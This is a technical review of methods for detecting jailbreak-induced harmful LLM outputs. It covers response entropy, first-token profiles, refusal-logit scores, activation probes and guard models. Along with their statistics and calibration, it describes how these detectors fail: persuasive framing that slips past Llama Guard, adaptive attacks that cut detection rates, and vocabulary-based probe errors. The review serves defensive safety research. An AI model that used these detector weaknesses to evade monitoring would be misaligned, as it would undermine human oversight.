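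Length can also bias the labels. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight uncertainty scores on factual questions, using seven ways of deciding whether an answer was correct. Length alone was competitive with the real uncertainty scores when the labels came from word overlap or text similarity, but it ranked last when judge models supplied the labels. Word overlap tends to penalise long answers, and some uncertainty scores rise with length, so the two appear to agree for a reason unrelated to correctness. On 450 answers with four human ratings each, judge models agreed with people best. A keyword check could cause the same problem in a safety study, because a longer response has more chances to contain a listed word.

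The direct way to control for length is to cut every response to the same number of tokens before averaging the entropies. This doesn't distort the entropies that remain, because the model's distribution at each position depends only on the text before it. However, the cut may come before the harmful part of an answer, and responses shorter than the limit are excluded. Repeating the analysis at several limits, such as 50, 100 and 200 tokens, shows how much the result depends on the limit.

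### Topic and format

Entropy varies widely between kinds of text unrelated to safety. Cheng and colleagues report branching factors for instruction-tuned models on ordinary tasks. The table shows the logarithms of these factors, which are average token entropies in nats.

| Model | Coding | Maths | Sentence completion | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
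| Qwen3-8B | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

Cheng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's output entropy was 0.88 nats higher for stories than for code. Shen and colleagues found a gap of 0.68 nats between safe and harmful outputs from the same model. The two studies may have computed entropy differently, since Cheng and colleagues used only the 100 most probable tokens at each position. Even so, a test set with more stories among the harmful answers and more code among the harmless ones could produce a gap of that size even if harmfulness itself had no effect on entropy. If the harmful requests were for malware and the harmless ones for poems, the harmful answers would have the lower entropy.

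Code is predictable because its syntax leaves few choices. An open bracket needs a closing one, and a variable keeps its name once the program has defined it. A story can continue in many directions at nearly every sentence. Lists probably fall in between, since the numbering and the repeated sentence pattern are easy to predict but the choice of the next item is open.

Other measurements also differ by type of text. *WaterMod* (2025), a study of watermarks in generated text, found lower average token entropy in generated code and maths solutions than in continuations of ordinary web text. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) estimated the sampling temperature at which a model best fits a given text, and got about 1.1 for jokes and 0.9 for code.

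Entropy can also vary with the programming language, so comparing code only with other code is not always a sufficient control. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), models wrote the same seven operations for graphics processors in several code formats. Average token entropy rose from 0.058 in CUDA, a widely used format, to 0.099 in TVM IR for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 0.101 to 0.160 for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

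The control pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same format. For example, a request for an email that tricks bank customers into giving up their passwords could be paired with a request for one that warns them about such tricks. The result is the share of pairs in which the harmful answer has higher entropy, which would be 50% by chance.

*REWIND* (2026) used a similar design to compare correct and incorrect answers. It sampled 20 responses to each of 500 maths problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In 88% of the problems that had both correct and incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had higher average entropy. Across all responses, average token entropy separated incorrect from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.746. If a jailbroken model writes less accurate answers than it otherwise would, an entropy gap between harmful and harmless answers may therefore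 reflect a difference in accuracy. Labellers should record whether each answer is correct as well as whether it is harmful.

Pairing harmful and harmless answers too closely can remove a difference that a detector could have used. If harmful answers have higher entropy because they need unusual technical terms, a harmless partner with the same terms will cancel that difference. Very close partners may also be borderline harmful themselves. The word-frequency classifier from the Jev study can check the pairing. If it still separates the two groups easily, they differ in vocabulary and the pairing has not worked.

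### Crossing jailbreak wrapping with harm

Pairing by topic doesn't help if only the harmful requests have jailbreak wrapping. A two-by-two design puts both harmful and harmless requests into the same wrapping and also sends both without it. Rubenbauer and colleagues filled three of the four cells. Their weighted surprisal scores for Mistral 7B's responses fit into the design like this:

| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
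|---|---|---|
| No wrapping | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Jailbreak wrapping | Not measured | 0.59 |

The explanation for the rise depends on the empty cell, the score for harmless requests in the same wrapping. If that score were 0.55, harm would add only 0.04 and the wrapping would explain nearly all of the rise. If it were 0.15, the wrapping would have little effect by itself, and the rise would come from combining it with a harmful request. The theory of a conflict with safety training predicts this second pattern, which statisticians call an interaction. The two rows need separate results because averaging the effect of harm over both would hide the interaction.

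Filling all four cells is difficult because a model with strong safety training refuses most plain harmful requests, so excluding refusals leaves almost no answers in the top right cell. Indirect wording can help, since Gemma answered far more of Karne's harmful requests when they were indirect than when they were blunt. The harmless requests would need the same indirect style. Wrapping can also make a model refuse or misunderstand a harmless request, so those responses need content labels too. Several wrappings are better than one, because a single wrapping may lead to nearly the same opening every time.

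### Decoding settings

Both groups need the same sampling rule, temperature, length limit and system prompt, and the researcher should compute entropy before temperature changes the probabilities. Otherwise, the settings could create the difference in entropy between the groups.

The number of attempts per request can also bias the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unchanged harmful request at a temperature of 0.8. The success rate was 100% by the keyword check and 50% by the Qwen3 judge. If a researcher samples each harmful request until the model complies but samples each harmless request only once, the harmful answers will include many unlikely draws, which will tend to have high surprisal even if harm has no effect. Taking the same number of samples from every request, and keeping all that qualify, avoids this bias.

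A result obtained with fixed settings, such as greedy decoding, may not hold when the model samples. Repeating the test at the settings people normally use would show whether it does.

### How many cases a test needs

For a detector that does no better than chance, the standard error of the AUROC with m harmful and n harmless cases is

√((m + n + 1) / 12mn)

With 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers, the standard error is about 0.058, so a detector no better than chance would score between 0.39 and 0.61 about 95% of the time. With 200 of each, the standard error falls to about 0.029 and the range narrows to between 0.44 and 0.56. The smaller group limits the precision, so 20 harmful answers and 500 harmless ones give a standard error of 0.066, which is worse than with 50 of each.

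Detecting a small effect takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true AUROC of 0.55 from 0.5, the value for random guessing, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 520 harmful and 520 harmless replies. At the rate of harmful answers in the audit by Mishra and colleagues, finding 520 would take roughly 5,400 replies without a refusal phrase.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but responses to the same prompt are not. The 1,360 human-rated responses from StrongREJECT answer only 39 prompts. Guo and colleagues therefore calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, with all their responses, instead of single responses. An entropy study should do the same. For a fixed number of responses, new prompts will usually provide more information than further samples from the old ones.

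## Which other detectors do better than average entropy?

Several detectors have better published scores than average entropy, but few studies test both on the same data. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) did, and average entropy came close to its best detector on two of three models. However, the paper measured average entropy on prompts, before the model had written anything.

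Most of the alternatives also score only the prompt. They can help decide whether to answer a request, but they give a refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt the same score. Response entropy can at least differ between the two. The table shows each kind of detector's input and whether it relies on refusal words.

| Detector | What it reads | What it judges | Refusal words |
|---|---|---|---|
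| Entropy trend | Token entropies along the prompt, at several layers | Prompt | Not used |
| Change-point detection | Token entropies along the prompt | Prompt | Not used |
| Top first-token probability | The largest probability at the first response token | Prompt | Not used |
| First-token profile | Probabilities of 500 selected tokens at the first response token | Prompt | Some of the 500 |
| Compliance–refusal margin | Logits of listed words at each response token | Response | Fixed list |
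| Hidden-state probe | The model's activations on the prompt | Prompt | Sometimes used to label training data |
| Guard model | The text itself | Prompt or response | Not used |

### Entropy trends along the prompt

A model computes a next-token distribution at every position in the prompt, so each prompt has a sequence of token entropies. Nikolenko and colleagues measured these at eight depths in the network. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, passes text through 32 layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into next-token probabilities. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's activations, which gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there.

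The researchers then reduced each sequence to a single number. One option is the average. Another is monotonicity, the share of steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts (down for Llama and Qwen3, up for Gemma). A third is Kendall's tau, the share of all pairs of positions in which entropy rises minus the share in which it falls.

If a prompt has entropies of 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2 nats, the average is 3.7. Entropy falls at three of the four steps, so monotonicity is 0.75 for a model whose typical direction is down. It falls in nine of the ten pairs of values and rises in one, so tau is −0.8. Reversing the order leaves the average at 3.7 but changes monotonicity to 0.25 and tau to +0.8.

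The test compared harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT with harmless prompts from two general datasets, giving six pairings. It did not check whether any model would answer the harmful requests. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six pairings. The middle layer is about 69% of the way through the network.

| Model | Monotonicity, middle layer | Average entropy, middle layer | Monotonicity, last layer | Average entropy, last layer |
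|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.663 | 0.865 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.861 | 0.929 | 0.919 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.638 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that averages carry little signal and the direction of change carries much more. This is true at the middle layer, especially in Llama. At the last layer, which gives ordinary token entropy, the average does better than monotonicity in Llama and almost as well in the other two models. It also needs only the model's output probabilities, while the middle-layer trend needs access to the model's activations.

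The last-layer figures may be too high. They come from an appendix in which every AUROC is above 0.5, and some are higher than the main text's figures for the same measure. For example, Gemma's last-layer monotonicity scores 0.656 in the appendix but 0.567 in the main text. The appendix seems to score each pairing in whichever direction works better. If high entropy indicates harm in some pairings and low entropy does in others, a detector with one fixed direction would do much worse than 0.912.

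The advantage of trends over simpler summaries also depends on the model. In Gemma's middle layer, the largest single entropy in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.759 for monotonicity and 0.796 for tau. In Llama, monotonicity had an AUROC of 0.931 an eighth of the way through the network, so the signal isn't confined to the middle layers.

Monotonicity failed as a detector when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones. JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste." When these replaced the ordinary harmless prompts, monotonicity's AUROC fell from 0.941 to 0.348 in Llama, from 0.941 to 0.347 in Qwen3 and from 0.759 to 0.436 in Gemma. Against StrongREJECT's harmful requests, Llama's AUROC was 0.09, meaning that the detector ranked the harmless prompt as more harmful in about 91% of pairs.

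Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the collapse to the similarity between the two groups. Similarity alone would lower the AUROC only to about 0.5, so a result far below that needs another explanation. Prompt length is a plausible one. Text usually becomes easier to predict as context builds up, so entropy tends to fall near the start. That fall takes up more of a short prompt than a long one. If JailbreakBench's harmless prompts are shorter than StrongREJECT's requests, they could show a stronger downward trend because of length alone.

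Prompt length may also explain another result from Llama. At the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, the largest entropy in the prompt separated harmful from ordinary harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.930. Longer prompts have more chances to contain an extreme value. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that length affects entropy and leave comparisons with length and perplexity to future work.

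The study used the pre-trained versions of Llama and Gemma, so safety training can't explain the trend in at least those two models. The trend might look different in models that have learned to refuse.

### Sudden changes in prompt entropy

Some automated attacks append a string of text, called an adversarial suffix, to a harmful request. Early suffixes were gibberish and easy to catch with perplexity, but newer attacks produce fluent ones. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, search for the point where such a suffix begins. Their detector takes the median entropy of the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions to the model, as a baseline. It subtracts this from the entropy at each token of the user's message and divides by a measure of the usual spread to get a standardised value, Z. It then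 keeps a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k)

The constant k, which is zero in the main tests, sets how much excess entropy to ignore. The detector flags the prompt when W reaches a threshold. If the Z values are 0.2, −0.5, 1.5, 1.0 and 2.0, W goes from 0.2 to 0, then to 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5. With a threshold of 4, the detector flags the prompt at the fifth token. W was last at zero after the second token, so the detector estimates that the suffix began at the third. If low entropy had followed a brief spike, W would have fallen back without reaching the threshold.

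Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the method on 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five kinds of attack and 1,012 harmless prompts. For Llama 2 7B, it had an AUROC of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.82. Perplexity over the whole message had an AUROC of 0.46, and the best version using short windows had an F1 of 0.74. The method raised 79.6% of its alarms inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the windowed versions.

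The researchers deliberately made the comparison hard for whole-message perplexity by choosing harmless prompts with the same range of perplexities as the attacks. The baselines measure surprisal, so the comparison doesn't show how average entropy would have done. The detector also recognises suffixes rather than harm. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that harmful requests without a suffix have about the same entropy as harmless ones, so the detector would probably miss a harmful request in plain language.

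### Which tokens the model is likely to start with

A detector that uses the tokens as well as their probabilities can distinguish a model that is sure to start with "Sorry" from one equally sure to start with "Certainly", which neither entropy nor the top first-token probability that Chen and colleagues used can do.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, built such a detector, called LADE. "Dark knowledge" is an older term for the information in a model's probabilities beyond its top choice. LADE works in three steps:

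1. A reference model, Llama-3-8B, reads 253 harmful requests and the harmless prompts from XSTest. For each token in the vocabulary, the software averages its probability of coming first in the response, separately for the two groups. It keeps the 500 tokens with the largest difference.
2. For a new prompt, the software reads the probabilities of those 500 tokens from the model it is protecting and rescales them to add up to one. If that model has a different vocabulary, the software first finds the closest matching tokens.
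3. The software measures how far this set of probabilities is from those of the five most similar harmful reference prompts. It blocks the prompt if the average distance is below a threshold, which is set so that about 90% of the reference prompts would fall within it.

On Llama-3-8B, LADE caught 96.5% of 833 new harmful requests and flagged 0.13% of 1,500 harmless prompts. The harmful requests had no jailbreak wrapping, and the model refuses most requests of that kind, so the good score could mean only that LADE predicts refusals.

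Lee and colleagues therefore tested a version that used only the tokens of ten refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". The table shows three of their six models.

| Model | Harmful prompts caught, refusal tokens only | Harmless prompts flagged, refusal tokens only | Accuracy, refusal tokens only | Accuracy with the other tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.8% | 38.9% | 0.76 | 0.92 |
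| Qwen2-7B | 93.9% | 45.8% | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 7.0% | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Refusal tokens alone catch almost all the harmful prompts, but on Mistral and Qwen2 they also flag a large share of harmless ones. Lee and colleagues attribute this to these models refusing less consistently. A single token was the most likely refusal token for 98.6% of harmful prompts on Qwen3, compared with 61.3% on Qwen2.

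The rescaling in the second step may be another cause. Suppose that, for a harmful prompt, the model assigns "Sorry" a probability of 0.8 and "I" a probability of 0.1, which rescale to 0.89 and 0.11. A harmless prompt with probabilities of 0.0008 and 0.0001 gives the same result, although the model will almost certainly start with neither token. If the refusal-only version rescales in the same way, it discards the total probability of a refusal, which is probably its most useful information. The test would then exaggerate how much the other tokens add.

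The extra tokens still seem to carry information of their own. When Lee and colleagues selected the tokens using only the 19 harmful requests that Llama-3-8B hadn't refused, 88% of the selection stayed the same and the results barely changed. However, a model can come close to refusing before it answers, so those 19 requests may have raised the probability of refusal openings. Most of the signal comes from training after pre-training. Accuracy was 0.68 on the pre-trained version of Gemma-7B and 0.94 on the version trained to follow instructions.

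LADE flagged far fewer of JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts than the entropy trend did, at least on some models. It flagged 1% of them on Llama-3-8B and 2% on Llama 2 7B, but 22% on Qwen2-7B and 28% on Mistral. It also flagged 82 of 500 ordinary instructions on Mistral, compared with one on Llama-3-8B. Like an entropy threshold, a first-token profile needs to be checked on each model it is used with.

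The first response token was the most informative, with an accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.92 for the second and 0.84 for the third. Combining all three gave no improvement. This agrees with other evidence that safety training mainly affects how a response begins. Because LADE needs only the first token, its result is available before anything harmful could appear in the response.

LADE needs little access to the model. With only the 20 most likely first tokens, which some commercial interfaces provide, it made the same decision as with the full distribution on 6,998 of 6,999 prompts. Lee and colleagues did not test entropy, so we don't know how close a single entropy value from the same distribution would come to LADE's accuracy.

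### Following the response as it begins

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, measure whether a response is moving towards compliance or refusal. They use one fixed list of words associated with compliance and another associated with refusal. At each token, the score is

S = mean compliance logit − mean refusal logit

Each mean covers the ten highest-scoring words on its list. A positive score means the model favours compliance words, whichever token it produces.

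The test used three kinds of jailbreak on four open models, with 60 harmful requests for each combination. Llama Guard 3 classified which attacks had succeeded, so the test compares harmful answers mainly with refusals. The average score over the first five tokens separated the two with an AUROC of 0.771. The number of tokens before the score first turned negative did about as well, at 0.784, and a classifier trained on 13 features of the scores reached 0.826.

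These results fall within the range that Shen and colleagues' figures imply for response entropy, but the models and attacks were different, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. An advantage of the score is that it needs only five tokens. Park and colleagues also report an entropy-based check, but they used it to rule out the possibility that their word lists were missing differences between certain attacks.

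Pooling all 720 responses makes the AUROC hard to interpret. Success rates ranged from 5% to 80% across the combinations of model and attack, so a score that only identified the model and the attack could do better than chance. Park and colleagues also point out that the same score can mean different things in different models. Such differences could hide a stronger relationship within each model.

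In a further test, a rule that used these scores to stop suspicious responses early cut the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, with no false alarms on plain harmless prompts. The reduction depended heavily on the attack. On Mistral, the success rate of one fictional-story attack fell from 80% to zero, but multi-turn attacks succeeded just as often as before on all four models.

This method depends on refusal words more directly than any other in the table, although it uses their logits rather than checking whether they appear in the text. It could detect when a model comes close to refusing but doesn't. It would be less useful for a model that refuses by changing the subject. Unlike LADE, it also needs the logit of every refusal word it tracks, so a list of the most likely tokens isn't enough.

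### Hidden-state probes and guard models

The simplest kind of hidden-state probe finds the average activations for harmful and harmless training prompts and checks which average a new prompt is closer to. Latent Guard works this way. Other probes learn a weight for each activation. All of these probes add very little computation, because the model produces the activations anyway.

Probes often seem excellent on prompts from the same sources as their training data. Mishra and colleagues found AUROCs of at least 0.998 on held-out prompts of this kind. But a classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 0.96 to 0.98, so those prompts were easy to separate by vocabulary.

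Probes that rely on vocabulary fail on harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Mishra and colleagues had a language model add such words to 236 harmless instructions, producing requests such as "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination." One was a request for synonyms for "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, but Latent Guard flagged it when reading the activations at the end of the request. Mishra and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that probes learn trigger words and fail on unfamiliar prompts, and Schwarz (2026), who found that AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when harmful and harmless prompts covered the same topics.

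More training data reduces false alarms caused by alarming words, but it can cause new ones on harmless requests in jailbreak wrapping. A linear probe trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples handled the alarming instructions well. But with its threshold set on those instructions, it flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrapping, while the models refused only about 4% of them.

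Guard models need no access to the main model, but running a second model takes time and memory. Lee and colleagues compared three guard models with LADE on harmful requests, jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts, using Llama-3-8B as the main model. All the detectors judged prompts, and the memory figures include the main model.

| Detector | Accuracy | Time per prompt | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
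| LADE | 0.969 | 34 ms | 15.0 GiB |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.947 | 553 ms | 28.5 GiB |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.852 | 86 ms | 37.3 GiB |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.575 | 15 ms | 15.5 GiB |

LADE's lead over WildGuard is small, and it may not hold on new data because Lee and colleagues chose LADE's threshold and number of tokens to maximize accuracy on these benchmarks. WildGuard was better on plain harmful requests, but LADE caught 78% of prompts from an attack called PAIR, compared with 55% for WildGuard. The two detectors differ much more clearly in how much computation they need.

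Using a lightweight detector to decide when to run a guard model can also save compute. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their entropy detector this way on a stream of mostly harmless prompts and avoided 17% to 22% of the calls to Llama Guard without reducing the quality of detection. Average entropy could be used the same way if it rarely scored harmful cases as safe.

None of these methods is secure against an attacker who knows how it works. Lee and colleagues used 50 harmful prompts to test an attack designed both to make Llama-3-8B comply and to evade the detector. LADE's detection rate fell from 100% to 48%, WildGuard's from almost 100% to 22%, and Llama Guard 3's from 100% to 2%. LADE's rate may have fallen less because LADE uses the same probabilities that the attacker needs to change to get a harmful answer.

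### What a detector adds to the model's own refusals

A model's refusals already act as a detector, catching some harmful requests and raising a false alarm whenever the model refuses a harmless one. Another detector is useful only if it catches harmful requests that the model would answer. Any detector can catch more of these by flagging more prompts, so Mishra and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

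The results depend heavily on the threshold. When it was set on ordinary harmless prompts instead, a linear probe flagged 79% of the harmful jailbreak prompts that the models had answered, but also 35% of harmless prompts that had been made to look suspicious. The models refused only 4.5% of those.

The main comparison used 1,712 reworded harmful requests and 536 reworded harmless ones on 15 open models. The table gives the median across models. The probe and the two text classifiers each learned from 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts.

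| Detector | Harmful requests caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% | – |
| Probability that the first token opens a refusal | 31.4% | – |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 22.5% | 0.62 |
| Latent Guard, just before the response | 43.9% | 0.78 |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 31.5% | 0.81 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 23.9% | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on sentence meaning | 32.7% | 0.79 |
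| Llama Guard 3 8B | 39.5% | 0.81 |

The linear probe has a higher AUROC than Latent Guard just before the response, but it catches far fewer harmful requests at this false-positive rate. AUROC alone would have been misleading here because it covers every possible threshold, including many that would flag too many harmless prompts for practical use.

Latent Guard, applied just before the response begins, catches the most unsafe replies. Its typical advantage over refusals is smaller than the difference between the medians in the table, because those medians come from different models. Within each model, the median gain is 7.4 percentage points. The audit of 135 replies indicated that part of this gain is an artefact of the keyword labels.

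The position of the reading also affects what the score means. At the end of the request, the model has read everything but hasn't yet processed the marker that tells it to respond. Just before the response, its activations largely reflect what it is about to write. To test whether a detector judges the request or predicts the model's behaviour, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models and selected the prompts that one refused and the other answered. They then measured how well each model's score predicted its own refusals on those prompts:

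Π = AUROC (model A) + AUROC (model B) − 1

If both scores rank the prompts the same way, they can't predict opposite decisions. An AUROC of 0.7 for one model then implies 0.3 for the other, and Π is zero. If each score tracks its own model's decisions, both AUROCs exceed 0.5 and Π is positive.

Latent Guard's Π was 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the response. Across all 38 probes and related detectors, those with a Π of 0.18 or less improved on refusals by a median of at most 3 points, while those with a Π of 0.25 or more gained 4 to 10 points. The successful detectors were therefore mostly predicting refusal, and they did better than the actual refusals because they also registered when the model nearly refused.

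Results from training on more examples of harm support this reading. A linear probe applied just before the response scored 8.2 points higher than refusals when trained on 100 examples of each kind, 3.2 points higher with 500, and 2.5 points lower with 2,000. As the probe learned to predict the harm labels, its scores followed the model's decision less closely.

Mishra and colleagues did not include response entropy among these detectors. Comparing entropy with refusals at the refusals' false-positive rate would show whether entropy, too, mostly reflects what the model has already refused.

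Llama Guard 3 typically caught 6.8 points more than refusals within each model. It doesn't read the main model's activations, so this gain can't come from predicting that model's decision. Its fixed threshold is a weakness. When requests it had flagged in plain form were wrapped in a persuasive argument, it flagged only 11% of them, although it still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before. Lowering the threshold would recover some of these cases but cause more false alarms. Jev, the commercial model that Guo and colleagues tested against response length, did better than both the probes and the refusals on the same prompts, but it requires a call to an outside service for each prompt.

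The models themselves also did worst on persuasive framing, refusing only 4.7% of the 750 harmful requests framed this way. One request asked how to fake invoices, under the pretext of fraud prevention. Gemma-3-12B explained the techniques, and neither Latent Guard nor Llama Guard 3 flagged the prompt. The model answered and both detectors missed the request in 366 cases for Llama-3-8B, 411 for Gemma-3-12B and 568 for Qwen3-8B. The keyword check determined which requests counted as answered, so some of these responses were probably harmless.

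## How should entropy be used on responses that keywords leave undecided?

Entropy can help decide which undecided responses a judge model or a person should read first, but it is too inaccurate to clear any of them as safe. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Record the token probabilities as the model writes each response.
2. Run the keyword check and set aside the responses without a listed phrase.
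3. Compute the response entropy of those responses.
4. Label a random sample of them by content, and use the sample to choose a threshold with a stated false-positive rate.
5. Send every response beyond the threshold to a judge model or a person.
6. Have a person read a random sample of the rest.

Responses that contain a listed phrase also need an occasional check. In the audit by Mishra and colleagues, 28 of the 129 responses that matched the list were not refusals.

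### Which interfaces return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read the full distribution of token probabilities at every position. If nobody saved the probabilities, running the prompt and finished response through the same model once will recover them. Commercial interfaces return much less, and often nothing for the newest models.

According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the company's interface returns at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and sometimes fewer than the developer requested. For reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* allows a request for log probabilities only if the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra does, but it reasons by default, so entropy measured with reasoning off describes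 responses that most users would never receive.

Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability settings as ignored and the matching field in the reply as always empty. Asking for log-probabilities produces no error, so a program has to check for the empty field.

Google's support for log probabilities is less clear. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains how to request them on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, with an example that asks for three tokens per position. Users of Google's developer forum have since reported trouble with newer models. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* describes getting no probabilities from either model, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* quotes an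 error message that the feature "is not supported for this model", on preview models where it had worked before. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* describes a newer Google interface that lacks the settings. These are users' reports, so the safest way to check whether a model returns log probabilities is to send a short test request.

| Model | Token probabilities | Tokens per position |
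|---|---|---|
| Open models run locally | Yes | Whole vocabulary |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Up to 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | – |
| Claude models, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to a user | Set in the request |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No, according to users | – |

If an interface returns no probabilities, a researcher can run the text through an open model, but that model's entropy may differ greatly from the entropy of the model that wrote the response. Repeated sampling is not a substitute because it gives every response to a prompt the same score.

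Several details of OpenAI's interface can distort the results. If the token the model produced is not among the 20 most likely, the interface reports its log probability as −9999. A single such token would add about 50 nats to the mean surprisal of a 200-token response. Entropy avoids this problem because it is calculated from the list of likely tokens, regardless of which one the model produced. The reply also has a separate field for a refusal message, with its own token probabilities, and a keyword check that reads only the main text would miss anything there. A content filter can also remove part of a reply. The interface marks these replies, which belong in a separate category.

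### How much the hidden tokens matter

With only the top k tokens visible, entropy has a known part and an unknown part. Let p₁ to pₖ be the visible probabilities, and let m be the hidden probability, which is one minus their sum. The known part is

A = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The unknown part depends on how the hidden probability is spread over the remaining V − k tokens of the vocabulary. It is smallest if a single token has all of it and largest if every hidden token has an equal share. The entropy H therefore lies between these bounds:

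A − m ln m ≤ H ≤ A − m ln m + m ln(V − k)

The gap between the bounds is m ln(V − k). With k = 20 visible tokens, m = 5% of the probability hidden and a vocabulary of V = 128,000, the gap is 0.05 × 11.76, or 0.59 nats. Shen and colleagues found differences of 0.37 to 0.68 nats between safe and harmful outputs, mostly by comparing refusals with harmful answers. The hidden tokens could therefore account for a difference as large as the one the detector is supposed to find.

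The true uncertainty is usually smaller, because no hidden token can be more likely than the least likely visible one. If the twentieth token has a probability of 0.002, the hidden 5% must cover at least 25 tokens. The hidden tokens then contribute at least 0.31 nats of entropy instead of 0.15, and still at most 0.74, so the gap shrinks to 0.43. Real distributions also tail off gradually and never come close to an equal split over 128,000 tokens.

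For a whole response, the gap is the average hidden probability multiplied by ln(V − k). Keeping it below 0.1 nats requires an average hidden probability under about 0.85%. Predictable text will often meet this condition, but open-ended text may not. Ignoring the hidden part therefore lowers the entropy of open-ended responses most and makes the groups look more alike than they are.

A detector can work without the exact entropy as long as its score is calculated the same way during calibration and in use. Treating all the hidden tokens as one extra token gives the lower bound, which can serve as the score if k never changes. A threshold for that score does not apply to full entropy, or to a provider that returns five tokens instead of 20. According to Google Cloud's reference documentation, the token that the model produced may not be among the top candidates on Google's interface, so the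 software has to treat such cases consistently too.

### Setting the threshold

The calibration responses should come from the same model and be ones that keywords leave undecided. Suppose a researcher calibrates on all safe responses instead, of which 75% are stock refusals with very low entropy and 25% are harmless answers. The researcher picks a threshold that 10% of these responses exceed. If no refusal exceeds it, the detector will flag 40% of the harmless answers (10% out of 25%), four times the intended rate.

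The labelled sample is also needed to determine whether high or low entropy indicates harm, since the direction varies between models and attacks. If neither direction clearly beats chance, there is no reason to use entropy on the undecided responses.

The researcher can then find the false-positive rate by ranking responses by entropy. Suppose the sample contains 99 undecided responses that are not harmful, and high entropy indicates harm. The researcher sets the threshold at the tenth-highest entropy. A new response of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so its chance of being a false positive is 10%.

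That figure is an average over possible calibration samples. With a particular sample of 99 responses, the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 16%. With 999 responses, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%. Rubenbauer and colleagues aimed for a rate of 25% using 50 harmless prompts, so their true rate could be anywhere from roughly 15% to 38%, even if later prompts are of the same kind.

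The precision of a recall estimate depends on the number of harmful answers in the sample. If the detector catches 20 of 50, the true recall is probably between 28% and 54%. If it catches 40 of 100, the range is 31% to 50%. If a random sample contains too few harmful answers, the researcher can collect extra ones to estimate recall but should leave them out when estimating how common harmful answers are. The final test needs responses that were not used to choose the threshold.

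The harmless part of the sample should be as varied as real use. One threshold for code and fiction would mostly flag fiction, which has much higher entropy. The sample should also include strangely formatted requests. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' answers to harmless multiple-choice questions spread more widely after jailbreak-style changes, such as adding a random string of characters at the end. The study looked at final answers rather than token entropy, but the result suggests that odd formatting could cause false alarms on harmless requests.

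### What a flag is worth

Suppose a model produces 1,000 undecided responses, of which 100 are harmful. The detector catches 40% of the harmful ones at a false-positive rate of 10%. It flags 40 harmful responses and 90 harmless ones, so reviewers read 130 responses, of which 31% are harmful. Of the 870 unflagged responses, 60 are harmful, or 6.9%.

This meaningfully reduces the reviewers' work, since 130 responses chosen at random would contain only 13 harmful ones. But most of the harmful responses are still unflagged, and an unflagged response is only somewhat less likely to be harmful than one chosen at random.

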